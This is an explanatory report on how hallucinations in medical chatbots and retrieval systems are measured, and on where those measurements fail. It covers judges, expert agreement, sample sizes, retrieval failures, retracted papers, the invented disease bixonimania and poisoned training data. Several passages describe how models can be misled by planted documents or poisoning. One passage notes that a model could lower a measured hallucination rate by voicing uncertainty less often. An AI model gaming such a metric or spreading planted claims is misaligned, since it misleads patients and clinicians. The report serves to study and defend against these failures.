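| Score with no penalty | 70 | 60 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 40 | 55 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −20 | 45 |

The guessing model scores higher only when wrong answers carry no penalty. *AA-Omniscience* cites Kalai and colleagues to explain why its main score penalises them. The penalty is 1 point, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025 and reported that frontier models scored only slightly above 0, which means they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. A year later, the top score was 67, on harder questions.

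A threshold of 50% may suit a quiz, but few patients would want a drug dose from a source that was 51% sure. A threshold of 99% would deduct 99 points for each error. The right penalty depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user compared with no answer, so no single penalty suits every medical question. The scheme also works only if a model can estimate how likely it is to be right.

Tools for detecting hallucinations can also mislabel expressions of uncertainty as hallucinations. Kim, Gal and colleagues re-tested 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, using two language models. The detection methods flagged these expressions more often than confident errors. If researchers used such a detector to compute a hallucination rate, a model could lower its rate by expressing uncertainty less often.

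### Validating an automated judge

Expert time is expensive, so many researchers use an automated judge, a language model that grades the answers. They can validate it by asking experts to label a random sample of claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the share of bad claims the judge catches and the share of good claims it wrongly flags.

Overall agreement with experts is a less useful figure, because most claims are usually sound. Suppose 100 of 2,000 claims are wrong, and a judge flags 90 of them along with 95 of the 1,900 sound claims. The judge agrees with the experts on almost 95% of claims, but more than half of the 185 claims it flags are sound, and its estimate of the error rate is 9.25% when the true rate is 5%.

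Researchers who know both shares can correct for this:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, that is (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5%. The correction holds only while the judge behaves as it did during validation. A new version of the judge, different instructions or a different medical specialty could change both shares, and researchers would then need new expert labels.

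Judges can also favour text from their own model family. To reduce this bias in AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis divides the grading among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These judges cannot open the sources that a submission cites, so Artificial Analysis instructs them to assess whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed". They could notice a missing reference, but they would pass a content failure, where a real source doesn't support the claim.

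Experts disagree with one another too, and this limits what validation can establish. A common measure of agreement between two people is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In Jiang and colleagues' study, kappa was 0.606 for the two gastroenterologists' initial judgements of whether each answer contained a hallucination.

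With a kappa of about that size, the measured hallucination rate can depend on how the doctors' judgments are combined. In an invented example, two doctors each flag 20 of 100 answers, and 14 of those answers are the same. The doctors agree on 88 answers: the 14 that both flagged and the 74 that neither did. They would be expected to agree on 68 by chance, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.625. The hallucination rate is 14% if both doctors must flag an answer, 20% according to either doctor alone, and 26% if one flag is enough.

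If researchers validate a judge against one doctor, the doctor's mistakes count against the judge. Suppose two doctors each independently mislabel 6% of answers. They would agree on about 89% of answers, and a perfect judge would agree with either of them on only 94%. The researchers could not show that the judge was any better than that, or tell from a disagreement alone who was wrong. Asking a third expert to settle disputes, as Jiang and colleagues did, makes the labels more reliable and raises the agreement a perfect judge can reach, but it cannot correct a mistake that the first two doctors share.

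### What a small sample can show

In the pancreatitis study, GPT-5.4 Thinking gave 24 answers with no hallucinations. By the usual 95% standard, this result is compatible with any true hallucination rate from zero to almost 12%. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of 24 answers in a row without a hallucination is (1 − *p*)^24, which falls to 5% when *p* is 11.7%.

| Answers with no errors | Highest true rate compatible with the result |
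|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a model makes no errors on a test, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers graded. Ruling out an error rate above one in 1,000 at that confidence level takes about 3,000 answers without an error, far more than a few specialists can grade by hand.

The small number of answers also limits comparisons between chatbots. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 each had one hallucination in 24 answers, which is too close to GPT-5.4's zero to rank the three. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview had five and DeepSeek-V3.2 had nine. DeepSeek's result is compatible with a true rate between about 19% and 59%, all of which is above GPT-5.4's upper limit, so the gap between those two is unlikely to be due to chance.

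The doctors rated seven of the 120 answers as a low safety risk and none as a moderate or high risk. This is reassuring about the typical answer, but even with all five chatbots pooled, the true rate of more dangerous answers could be as high as 2.5%.

These limits account only for chance. They apply to patients' questions only if the test questions are similar, and Jiang and colleagues deliberately chose a balanced set instead of the most common questions. A chatbot can also answer the same question differently on another day. When the researchers asked six of the questions twice more, the chatbots' rankings for overall quality barely changed, but this check did not cover hallucinations.

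### How rarely medical studies measure hallucination

Many medical studies do not count hallucinations. The most complete survey of studies of medical retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems is *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026). It is a scoping review, which means it maps the research without pooling the results, and it covers 157 studies published or posted between January 2024 and May 2026.

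| What researchers did | Studies |
|---|---|
| Asked people to evaluate the system | 94 of 157 (60%) |
| Tested the retrieval step separately | 47 of 157 (30%) |
| Checked whether evidence supported the answers | 41 of 157 (26%) |
| Checked individual claims or statements | 17 of 157 (11%) |
| Checked whether citations were correct | 12 of 157 (8%) |
| Tested the system in a clinical workflow or with its intended users | 17 of 157 (11%) |
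| Reported how well human graders agreed | 26 of the 94 with human evaluation (28%) |
| Reported a safeguard against bias in an automated judge | 15 of the 41 that used one (37%) |

Almost three-quarters of these studies did not check whether the evidence supported the answers, although providing evidence is the purpose of retrieval. Many may still have tested factuality by comparing the answers with an answer key. But without testing retrieval or groundedness, researchers cannot tell whether a wrong answer came from a bad passage or from a model that failed to use a good one. The reviewers' search terms included "evaluation" and "hallucination", so such checks may be even rarer in medical RAG research as a whole.

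*Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in one specialty, with only two of the 11 studies it reviewed counting hallucinations. In one of the two, GPT-4 and Llama 2 extracted cognitive test results from medical notes. GPT-4 invented three scores and Llama 2 invented 27, but the answer key was GPT-4's output after human correction, which gave GPT-4 an advantage.

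The other study found no fabricated answers among 60 replies to caregivers' questions, but put factual accuracy at 93%. Some replies therefore contained errors that the researchers did not count as fabrication, and someone who read only the fabrication figure could conclude that the chatbot had made no errors.

Quality scores are a poor substitute for counting errors. In the pancreatitis study, GPT-5.4 Thinking had the lowest average score on DISCERN, a standard scale for rating patient information, even though it was the only chatbot with no hallucinations. DeepSeek had nine hallucinations and scored higher. A well-organised answer that explains the treatment options can earn a good score and still contain a false statement.

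A test can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM MedHallu*, a database entry covering results from 13 models, lists MedHallu as saturated. MedHallu requires a model to label a given medical answer as hallucinated or faithful. A high score shows that a model can recognise errors in that format, but not that it rarely makes them in its own answers.

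Test makers can replace saturated questions with harder ones, but the new scores are then not comparable with earlier ones. When Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience in October 2026, most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. The company also keeps some questions private, in case models have seen the public ones in training. Across 86 models, average scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points, so memorisation probably has little effect on the results.

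## Where retrieval goes wrong, step by step

A RAG system can fail when it searches for passages, when the model chooses which of them to rely on, or when it writes the answer. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had medical experts check each step. The figures below come from the revised version of the paper.

The researchers used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online consultation service, and 100 case descriptions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, answered each question with and without retrieval, giving 800 answers. Both models date from 2024, so the error rates are for a generation of models that developers have since replaced.

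The team chose a typical retrieval set-up after surveying 35 published medical RAG studies. MedCPT, an embedding model trained on searches of the research index PubMed, compared each question with passages from PubMed, medical textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. The 16 closest passages went into the prompt.

The researchers judged those passages against a list of essential facts that a good answer should contain. Clinicians had already marked these facts in a physician's answer to each of the patients' questions. GPT-4o picked them out of expert explanations for the exam questions, and a medical student who checked seven of those questions agreed with 81% of its choices. There were 1,924 essential facts in total, almost ten per question.

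Nine medical students compared every passage with every essential fact for its question and traced the references in each answer back to the passages. Nine residents and fellows (doctors in specialist training) judged whether each statement was factual and whether each answer included the essential facts. They did not know which model had written an answer or whether it had used retrieval. Together, the 18 experts made 80,482 judgements.

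### What happens to an average question

The table shows what happens to an average question as it moves through the system, with GPT-4o writing the answer. The citation counts are approximate and exclude the few answers with no identifiable reference.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Passages retrieved | 16 |
| Relevant passages among them | 3.5 |
| Essential facts that the 16 passages contain | 40.7% |
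| Relevant passages that GPT-4o cites | 1.8 |
| Irrelevant passages that GPT-4o cites | 2.6 |
| References that match no retrieved passage | 0.5 |
| Essential facts that the cited passages contain | 30.6% |

Most of the loss occurs in the search, before the model writes anything. A passage counted as relevant if it even partly supported one essential fact, so a stricter definition would have produced lower figures. The averages also don't show that 31% of questions had no relevant passages among the 16, while the rest had about five each.

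For exam-style cases, 15.5% of the retrieved passages were relevant, compared with 28.1% for patients' questions. MedCPT retrieves text that resembles the question, but the evidence that settles a case may not resemble it. A description of a tired patient who has gained weight will be similar to other passages about tiredness, but the diagnosis may depend on how to read a thyroid test. Similar wording can also bring up passages on an unrelated subject. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of that material in its answer.

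Retrieving more passages was only a partial remedy. Each extra passage added few essential facts, and the share of irrelevant passages rose.

GPT-4o then cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones and left about half of the relevant ones uncited, while Llama left almost three-quarters uncited. About a third of Llama's references matched none of the retrieved passages, and when the researchers looked up a sample of those, they could not confirm the existence of 77% of them. For GPT-4o, 11% of references matched none of the retrieved passages, and the researchers could not confirm the existence of 13% of the ones they looked up.

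### The effect on the answers

Retrieval did not improve either model's answers on any of the study's overall measures.

| Measure | Change for GPT-4o with retrieval | Change for Llama-3.1-8B with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated factual | −6.0 points (68.0% to 62.0%) | −1.0 (39.5% to 38.5%) |
| Individual statements rated factual | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers rated complete | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Essential facts included | −0.3 | −5.3 |
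| Correct answers on 308 exam questions | −0.6 (71.1% to 70.5%) | −3.6 (49.4% to 45.8%) |

The largest change, GPT-4o's six-point drop, is 12 answers out of 200, which chance could explain. The experts also disagreed a good deal about what was factual. A second expert re-graded a random sample, and the team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.512 for factuality, compared with 0.742 for completeness and 0.757 for the relevance of passages.

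When errors are rare, an alpha of 0.512 can mean that experts disagree on nearly as many statements as are false. Suppose 6% of statements are false. Two experts who applied the label at random at that rate would disagree on about 11% of statements, so an alpha of 0.512 means that they actually disagree on 5.5%, more than three times GPT-4o's 1.6-point change. The same expert graded all four answers to a question, so strict or lenient graders should not have favoured either method. Even so, the factuality results are better evidence that retrieval failed to help than that it did harm. Llama's loss of essential facts is better supported, because it is based on 1,924 facts and a measure with better agreement.

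Errors were more common in statements that cited irrelevant passages. Experts rated 4.8% of GPT-4o's statements as not factual when they cited an irrelevant passage, compared with 2.9% when they cited a relevant one. For Llama, the figures were 14.7% and 6.0%. In one answer, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used that dose but did not examine its safety. The irrelevant passages may not have caused all of the difference, since a hard question can lead to both a poor search and a wrong answer.

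The completeness results come closer to showing cause and effect, because the researchers could check whether the same model had included the same fact without retrieval.

| What happened to the evidence for an essential fact | GPT-4o included the fact, without and with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B included the fact, without and with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% to 66.8% | 51.9% to 57.1% |
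| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% to 58.8% | 52.0% to 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% to 56.4% | 46.7% to 39.4% |

Retrieval helped when the search found the evidence and the model used it. When the search missed the evidence, both models became more likely to leave out facts they had included without retrieval. The retrieved passages seem to have shifted the answers towards whatever the search returned.

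### Repairing the search

Kim, Sohn and colleagues then tried to fix the search and the choice of passages. Their first change was query reformulation, in which the model writes its initial reasoning about the case and the system searches with that text instead of the original question. If the model names a likely diagnosis in its reasoning, the search can find passages about that diagnosis even when it isn't in the question.

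The second change was a filter, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that the team trained on the experts' relevance labels. It examines the top 256 passages and discards those it classifies as irrelevant. If none survive, the model answers without passages. The filter had an F1 score of 0.62, where

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision here is the share of kept passages that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages that were kept. GPT-4o, used as a filter without special training, scored 0.44 out of a possible 1.

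The team tested nine models on 2,374 multiple-choice questions from five medical benchmarks, none of which they had used to build the filter. The table lists the models by their performance without retrieval, from weakest to strongest.

| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Change with ordinary retrieval | Change with repaired retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | +2.1 points | +6.6 points |
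| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | −0.3 | +3.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 | −1.0 |

Repaired retrieval beat ordinary retrieval for every model. Its advantage over no retrieval generally shrank as the models improved, and disappeared for the best two. GPT-5.4 scored 2.6 points lower with ordinary retrieval than with none, a drop outside the range of chance. Its one-point drop with repaired retrieval could be due to chance. On 1,278 published clinical cases from the JAMA journals, ordinary retrieval cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 85.4% to 80.4%, and the repair raised it to 84.4%.

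A likely explanation is that a strong model has already learned most of what the passages contain, so good passages add little while bad ones can still cause errors. Retrieval can still help strong models by supplying information missing from their training, such as a newly approved drug or a hospital's own protocol, but exam questions mostly test settled knowledge. The team tested only systems that search once for every question. It did not test systems that decide when to search, or commercial products such as OpenEvidence.

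Many of the original faults remained after the repair. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, experts checked the passages for 27 of the JAMA cases. The share of relevant passages among the top eight rose from 41.7% to 53.7%, but 36.3% of the passages that Llama cited were still irrelevant. The number of cases with no relevant passage rose from five to six.

The team also tried the system on 2,019 dermatology consultations from Yale's hospitals. With the repaired search, Llama-3.1-8B's first suggestion matched a recorded diagnosis in 54.7% of cases, up from 44.2% without retrieval. Dermatologists then reviewed 40 of the cases without knowing which method had produced each list of diagnoses. The lists omitted a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases with each method: no retrieval, ordinary retrieval and the repaired search. Forty cases are too few to rule out a difference, but the review found no sign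 that better average accuracy reduced these omissions.

### When the passages are not enough to answer

If a search fails to find the answer, the model should usually say so. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies why models often answer anyway. It calls a set of passages sufficient if one can construct a plausible answer to the question from them, and insufficient if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

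A passage on the right topic can still be insufficient to answer the question. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the passage places him in Paris. This is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. The definition does not require the answer to be true, so a page with a misprinted daily limit for paracetamol is sufficient for a question about that limit. An accurate page on fever that doesn't give the limit is insufficient.

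Because the definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, software can apply it while a system is running. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. The researchers used it to sort questions from three general-knowledge benchmarks. In one, which requires a model to combine two to four facts, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient passages.

Supplying passages made models abstain less often. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since many passages contained the answer. Gemini's starting rate probably also partly reflects its instructions, because a model of its size is unlikely to know none of the answers. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient.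 Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text may raise a model's confidence.

A system that refused to answer whenever the passages were insufficient would lose many correct answers, since models were right on 35–62% of such questions. In some cases the model had learned the answer in training, in some the passages supplied the one fact it lacked, and in some it guessed correctly between two options. Better searching would not prevent every error, because models also gave wrong answers when the passages were sufficient.

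The researchers therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of how likely it was to be right. A simple statistical model turned these into a risk score, and the system abstained when the score was too high. With a stricter threshold, the system answers fewer questions but gets a larger share of them right. For example, a system that answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 56 right has a coverage of 70% and an accuracy of 80% on the questions it answers.

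Adding the sufficiency label raised Gemini's accuracy by more than five points on one benchmark when it answered about 70% of the questions. Gemma 27B, a smaller model, gained more than ten points on the same benchmark at the strictest thresholds, but nothing on another benchmark where it was usually wrong. Training models to say "I don't know" worked less well, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

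These tests used 2024 models and no medical questions. The problem is still likely to matter in medicine, because the Yale-led team's search found no relevant passage for almost a third of medical questions.

### When retrieval adds findings to an X-ray report

Retrieval can also introduce errors the model would not have made alone. *When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a system that drafts chest X-ray reports. The system finds three similar X-rays from other patients and puts their reports in the prompt as a guide.

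The researchers gave 100 X-rays to LLaVA-1.5, an older general-purpose model that can process images. For each X-ray, it wrote one report from the image alone, one with the three retrieved reports, and one with three deliberately mismatched reports. Software then labelled the findings in each report, and the researchers compared them with the radiologist's. They called a finding a retrieval-induced hallucination if it appeared in the generated report and a retrieved report but not in the radiologist's.

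| Reports supplied to the model | Generated reports with an unsupported finding | Generated reports with a retrieval-induced hallucination | F1 for clinical findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 0% | 0.201 |
| Three from similar X-rays | 80% | 76% | 0.402 |
| Three mismatched | 98% | 98% | 0.043 |

Some matches would occur by chance, because three retrieved reports mention many findings. To estimate how many, the researchers compared reports the model had written from the image alone with the retrieved reports, which it had not seen. Only 18% of the image-only reports contained an unsupported finding that also appeared in the retrieved reports, far below 76%.

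Retrieval introduced these errors but also doubled the F1 score. In 55 of the 100 cases, it led the model to include a real finding that the model had missed when given only the image. A developer who looked only at F1 would have seen a clear improvement.

The model often copied from the retrieved reports. When the prompt included similar reports, 95% of the reports it wrote contained at least eight consecutive words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the radiologist's. The copied details included another patient's goitre, another patient's catheter and the statement "right breast is absent". A clinician who trusted such a report could enter one patient's surgical history in another's record.

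The errors began with the search. For 24 of the 28 X-rays with no labelled abnormality, it returned at least one abnormal report. The embedding model appears to have matched images mainly by anatomy and by how the X-ray was taken, not by disease. Nearly all the best matches had similarity scores between 0.86 and 0.98, and the score did not predict harm. The error rate was 80% in the quarter of cases with the lowest similarity and 84% in the quarter with the highest. Keeping only very similar reports would therefore not have removed the dangerous ones.

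In a simulation, Idoko and colleagues kept only retrieved reports whose findings overlapped enough with those in the radiologist's report. This removed 61% of the unsupported findings without losing any of the useful ones. A working system could not apply this rule, because the radiologist's report would not exist yet. When they used the model's own first reading instead, the retained reports covered only 16% of the real findings, down from 60%. The researchers suggest using a separate classifier trained on chest X-rays.

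The 100 X-rays came from only 27 patients, and the model missed most real findings under every condition. A specialised radiology model might copy much less, so the 76% rate should not be applied to hospital products. The study shows that a retrieved document can be accurate about its own patient and still cause a false statement about another.

### How an early error spreads

In one case from the Yale-led team's repaired pipeline, an early error steered a later search. The child had ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne bacterial infection, but the model's initial reasoning favoured parvovirus B19, a common childhood infection. The system searched with that reasoning and retrieved evidence about parvovirus but nothing on ehrlichiosis.

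Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) describe the general process in *SoK*, a survey of systems in which the model controls its own searches. At step *t*, the system has a working memory *M*ₜ, which contains the question, the passages found so far and the model's interim conclusions. The model uses this memory to write its next query, and the system adds the result, *o*ₜ:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ ∪ {*o*ₜ}

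In this basic form, the system only adds to its memory, so a wrong conclusion remains available to every later step. The model can correct the error if a later passage contradicts it, but such a passage is harder to find once the error has shaped the queries. The survey lists compounding hallucination as a risk of these systems but does not measure how often it happens.

A simple calculation shows why correction matters. Suppose each search has probability *e* of introducing an error when the memory has none, and probability *r* of leading the model to correct an existing one. After *n* searches, the probability that the memory contains an error is

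*e* / (*e* + *r*) × [1 − (1 − *e* − *r*)^*n*]

If *e* is 2% and the model never corrects itself, the probability after 20 searches is 33%. It falls to 15% if each search has a 10% chance of prompting a correction, and to 4% if the chance is 50%. Two systems that make new errors at the same rate can therefore differ greatly in how many errors reach the final report.

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured hallucination in conversations of several turns. Their benchmark, *MedBench v5*, includes 90 cases that they adapted into such conversations. They created eight versions of each case by withholding information, delaying it, inserting a contradiction or combining these changes. An automated judge marked a claim as a hallucination if it lacked support in the information released by that point, contradicted the case or conflicted with the reference answer.

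The benchmark then tracks what happens to the unsupported claims. Imagine a patient with stomach pain who has said nothing about medicines, and a model that states she takes ibuprofen every day. Four kinds of measure apply:

- **Initiation** counts the invented fact when it first appears.
- **Propagation** covers two rates. Persistence is the share of invented facts that reappear in later turns. Cross-contamination is how often the model reasons from one, for example by recommending a test for an ibuprofen ulcer.
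- **Anchoring** includes the share of the evidence for the final diagnosis that is invented.
- **Contradiction interaction** records whether conflicting information, such as the patient saying she takes no painkillers, makes the model withdraw the claim or invent an explanation for the conflict.

Missing, delayed or contradictory information had little effect on how often models invented facts. It more often increased cross-contamination and made models worse at dropping unsupported claims (persistence), especially when information was both missing and delayed. Contradictions had mixed effects and sometimes made models more cautious.

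The benchmark also provides newer evidence on whether models recognise when they lack information. In text-only cases with information withheld, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified at least 95% of the gaps and reached a premature conclusion in no more than 6% of cases. Results were worse in cases that included medical images.

| Model, on cases with images | Premature conclusions with full information | Premature conclusions with missing and delayed information | Final evidence that the case supported, with full information | Final evidence that the case supported, with missing and delayed information |
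|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 33% | 91% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 53% | 87% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40% | 33% | 95% | 89% |

Claude and Gemini reached conclusions too early far more often, while the share of supported evidence in their final answers fell by only six percentage points. Checking only whether the final evidence was real would have missed most of the deterioration. But there were only 15 image cases, so Claude's 33% represents about five of them.

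The automated judge is another weakness. On a sample of 440 answers from the wider benchmark, its scores agreed only modestly with human ratings (weighted kappa 0.32). That check did not cover the labels for how hallucinations spread, which may be more or less reliable. The conversations also gave the models information directly, without a search. A model that searches can also go wrong when choosing which evidence to see next.

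## When the source is false, retracted or planted

A model can find a relevant passage, report it accurately and cite it correctly, and still give a wrong answer because the passage is wrong. A groundedness check passes this answer, just as it would pass the one that repeated the misprinted 8-gram limit for paracetamol.

Errors from false sources can outnumber the ones a groundedness check catches. Suppose 3% of the passages a system relies on are false, and the model misreports 2% of all passages. The check can catch the 2%, but in another 2.9% of answers (98% × 3%) the model accurately repeats a false passage. If the model never misreported anything, that share would rise to 3%.

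### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers for serious errors or misconduct, but copies often stay online without the retraction notice. Between June and September 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested how nine free AI tools handled 15 retracted papers (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). Three of the tools (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) are designed for researchers.

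The researchers sampled the ten most cited retracted papers and five recent retractions. The sample included Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism and a 2020 trial of hydroxychloroquine for Covid. For each paper, the researchers asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They then asked whether the journal had retracted it, and why. They counted vague wording, such as calling a paper "controversial", as wrong.

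| Tool | Papers with all five answers right | Papers cited without a warning in the overview or article list | Answers whose grade changed on a second try |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 7% |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 3% |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 23% |
| Copilot | 4 | 2 | 11% |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 25% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 11% |
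| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 9% |

The research tools did worst, giving no fully correct set of answers in 45 attempts, while the general chatbots gave 36 in 90. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some research tools rely on fixed copies of databases, which miss later retractions. They also tested OpenEvidence on some of the papers. It did well on topic overviews but was poor at identifying retracted papers.

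The overview results may overstate how well some tools did, because a tool that didn't mention a paper got the same credit as one that recognised the retraction. The sample is also too small to rank the general chatbots. ChatGPT 5's result of eight out of 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 27% to 79%. The study covered only free versions, and developers have since replaced many of the models.

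A retracted paper's conclusions aren't always wrong. The sample included a large trial of the Mediterranean diet that the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted in 2018 because of flaws in how the researchers had assigned participants to diets. The journal published a corrected analysis at the same time, with similar results. A good answer would therefore include both the retraction and the reason for it.

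### Outdated guidelines

A guideline can become wrong without anyone retracting it. In 2016, the US Preventive Services Task Force said some people in their sixties could choose whether to start daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. Since 2022, it has advised against starting at 60 or older. A search that ranks documents by similarity to the query could return either guideline.

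There is less evidence on outdated sources than on retracted ones. *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 4,695 cases, 96 of which involve outdated knowledge. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout did particularly badly on these when answering questions about patients' case reports. But the benchmark did not involve a search, so it doesn't measure how often a clinical RAG tool would retrieve an old guideline when a newer one exists.

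### A disease invented for a test

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and attributed it to blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts about it and put two papers on a preprint server, which hosts research that has not been peer reviewed.

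The papers contained many clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and one paper stated that it was made up. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls thanking colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and crediting the Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding.

The abstract of *Bixonimania* (2024), one of the two papers, opens like that of a real study, describing a "recently identified dermatological condition" and a randomised trial with 50 participants. A RAG system that retrieved only this passage would miss the admission elsewhere that the study was fake.

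Within weeks, chatbots were presenting the disease as real. Microsoft's Copilot described it as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition* reports that Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000 people. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the first suggestions were real conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

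She had designed the experiment to show how text from the web enters a model's training data. But developers rarely retrain a model within weeks, so the earliest answers probably came from live web searches.

A peer-reviewed article then cited one of the fake papers. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, published in the journal *Cureus*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes and described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the disease look more credible to language models. *Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026.

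The preprint server withdrew the paper by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) on 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting it and three days after *Nature* reported on the experiment. Chatbots' answers had already begun to change. ChatGPT called the disease "made-up" on 11 March but still sometimes described it as a "proposed subtype", according to Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist*. Google said Gemini's original answer came from an older model. The corrected answers are weak evidence that models have become better at spotting fakes, because a chatbot that searches the web can now find articles exposing this one.

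The experiment showed that claims from a few planted documents can reach users, but the published accounts don't give the share of answers that were wrong. Bixonimania was also an easy case because no genuine research contradicted the fake papers, whereas a false page about diabetes would compete with thousands of sound ones.

### Self-published pages and planted documents

AI answers can repeat claims from pages that don't look like research. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times report in the Miami Herald, describes an experiment by the BBC podcast host Thomas Germain. He published a blog post ranking himself first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs. A day later, Google repeated the claim and cited his victory in a championship he had made up. Google replied that most examples of this kind are searches people wouldn't make. But a patient could easily search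 for a new supplement or a very rare disease, and those searches may also turn up few reliable pages.

The same report describes an analysis by Oumi, an AI startup, of 4,326 Google searches. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sources in AI Overviews. Inaccurate answers cited Facebook slightly more often than accurate ones (7% compared with 5%). These were general-knowledge questions, and a Facebook page can belong to a hospital or to someone selling a cure.

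Someone could also deliberately add false documents to a medical collection that a RAG system searches. A hospital's library is much smaller than the web, so a planted document might be one of only a few that match a query, and staff may trust it because it comes from their own system.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment on training data rather than document stores. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation. Harmful responses rose by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard tests did not change, so those tests would have missed the problem. A filter that compared the model's answers with a database of established medical relationships flagged 91.9% of the harmful responses, though about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm.

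A contaminated document store should be easier to repair than a model trained on false data. The operator can delete a false document once someone finds it, but removing what a model has learned from its training data is much harder.

### When the falsehood is in the question

The false statement can also come from the user. A patient may misremember the name of a test, or a doctor may paste in a record that contains an error. If the model builds on the mistake, its answer is faithful to the input but factually wrong.

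In *Multi model assurance analysis*, Omar and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail. These included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info*). Six models accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. Omar says the chatbots often expanded on the false information as well as repeating it (Mount Sinai, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*).

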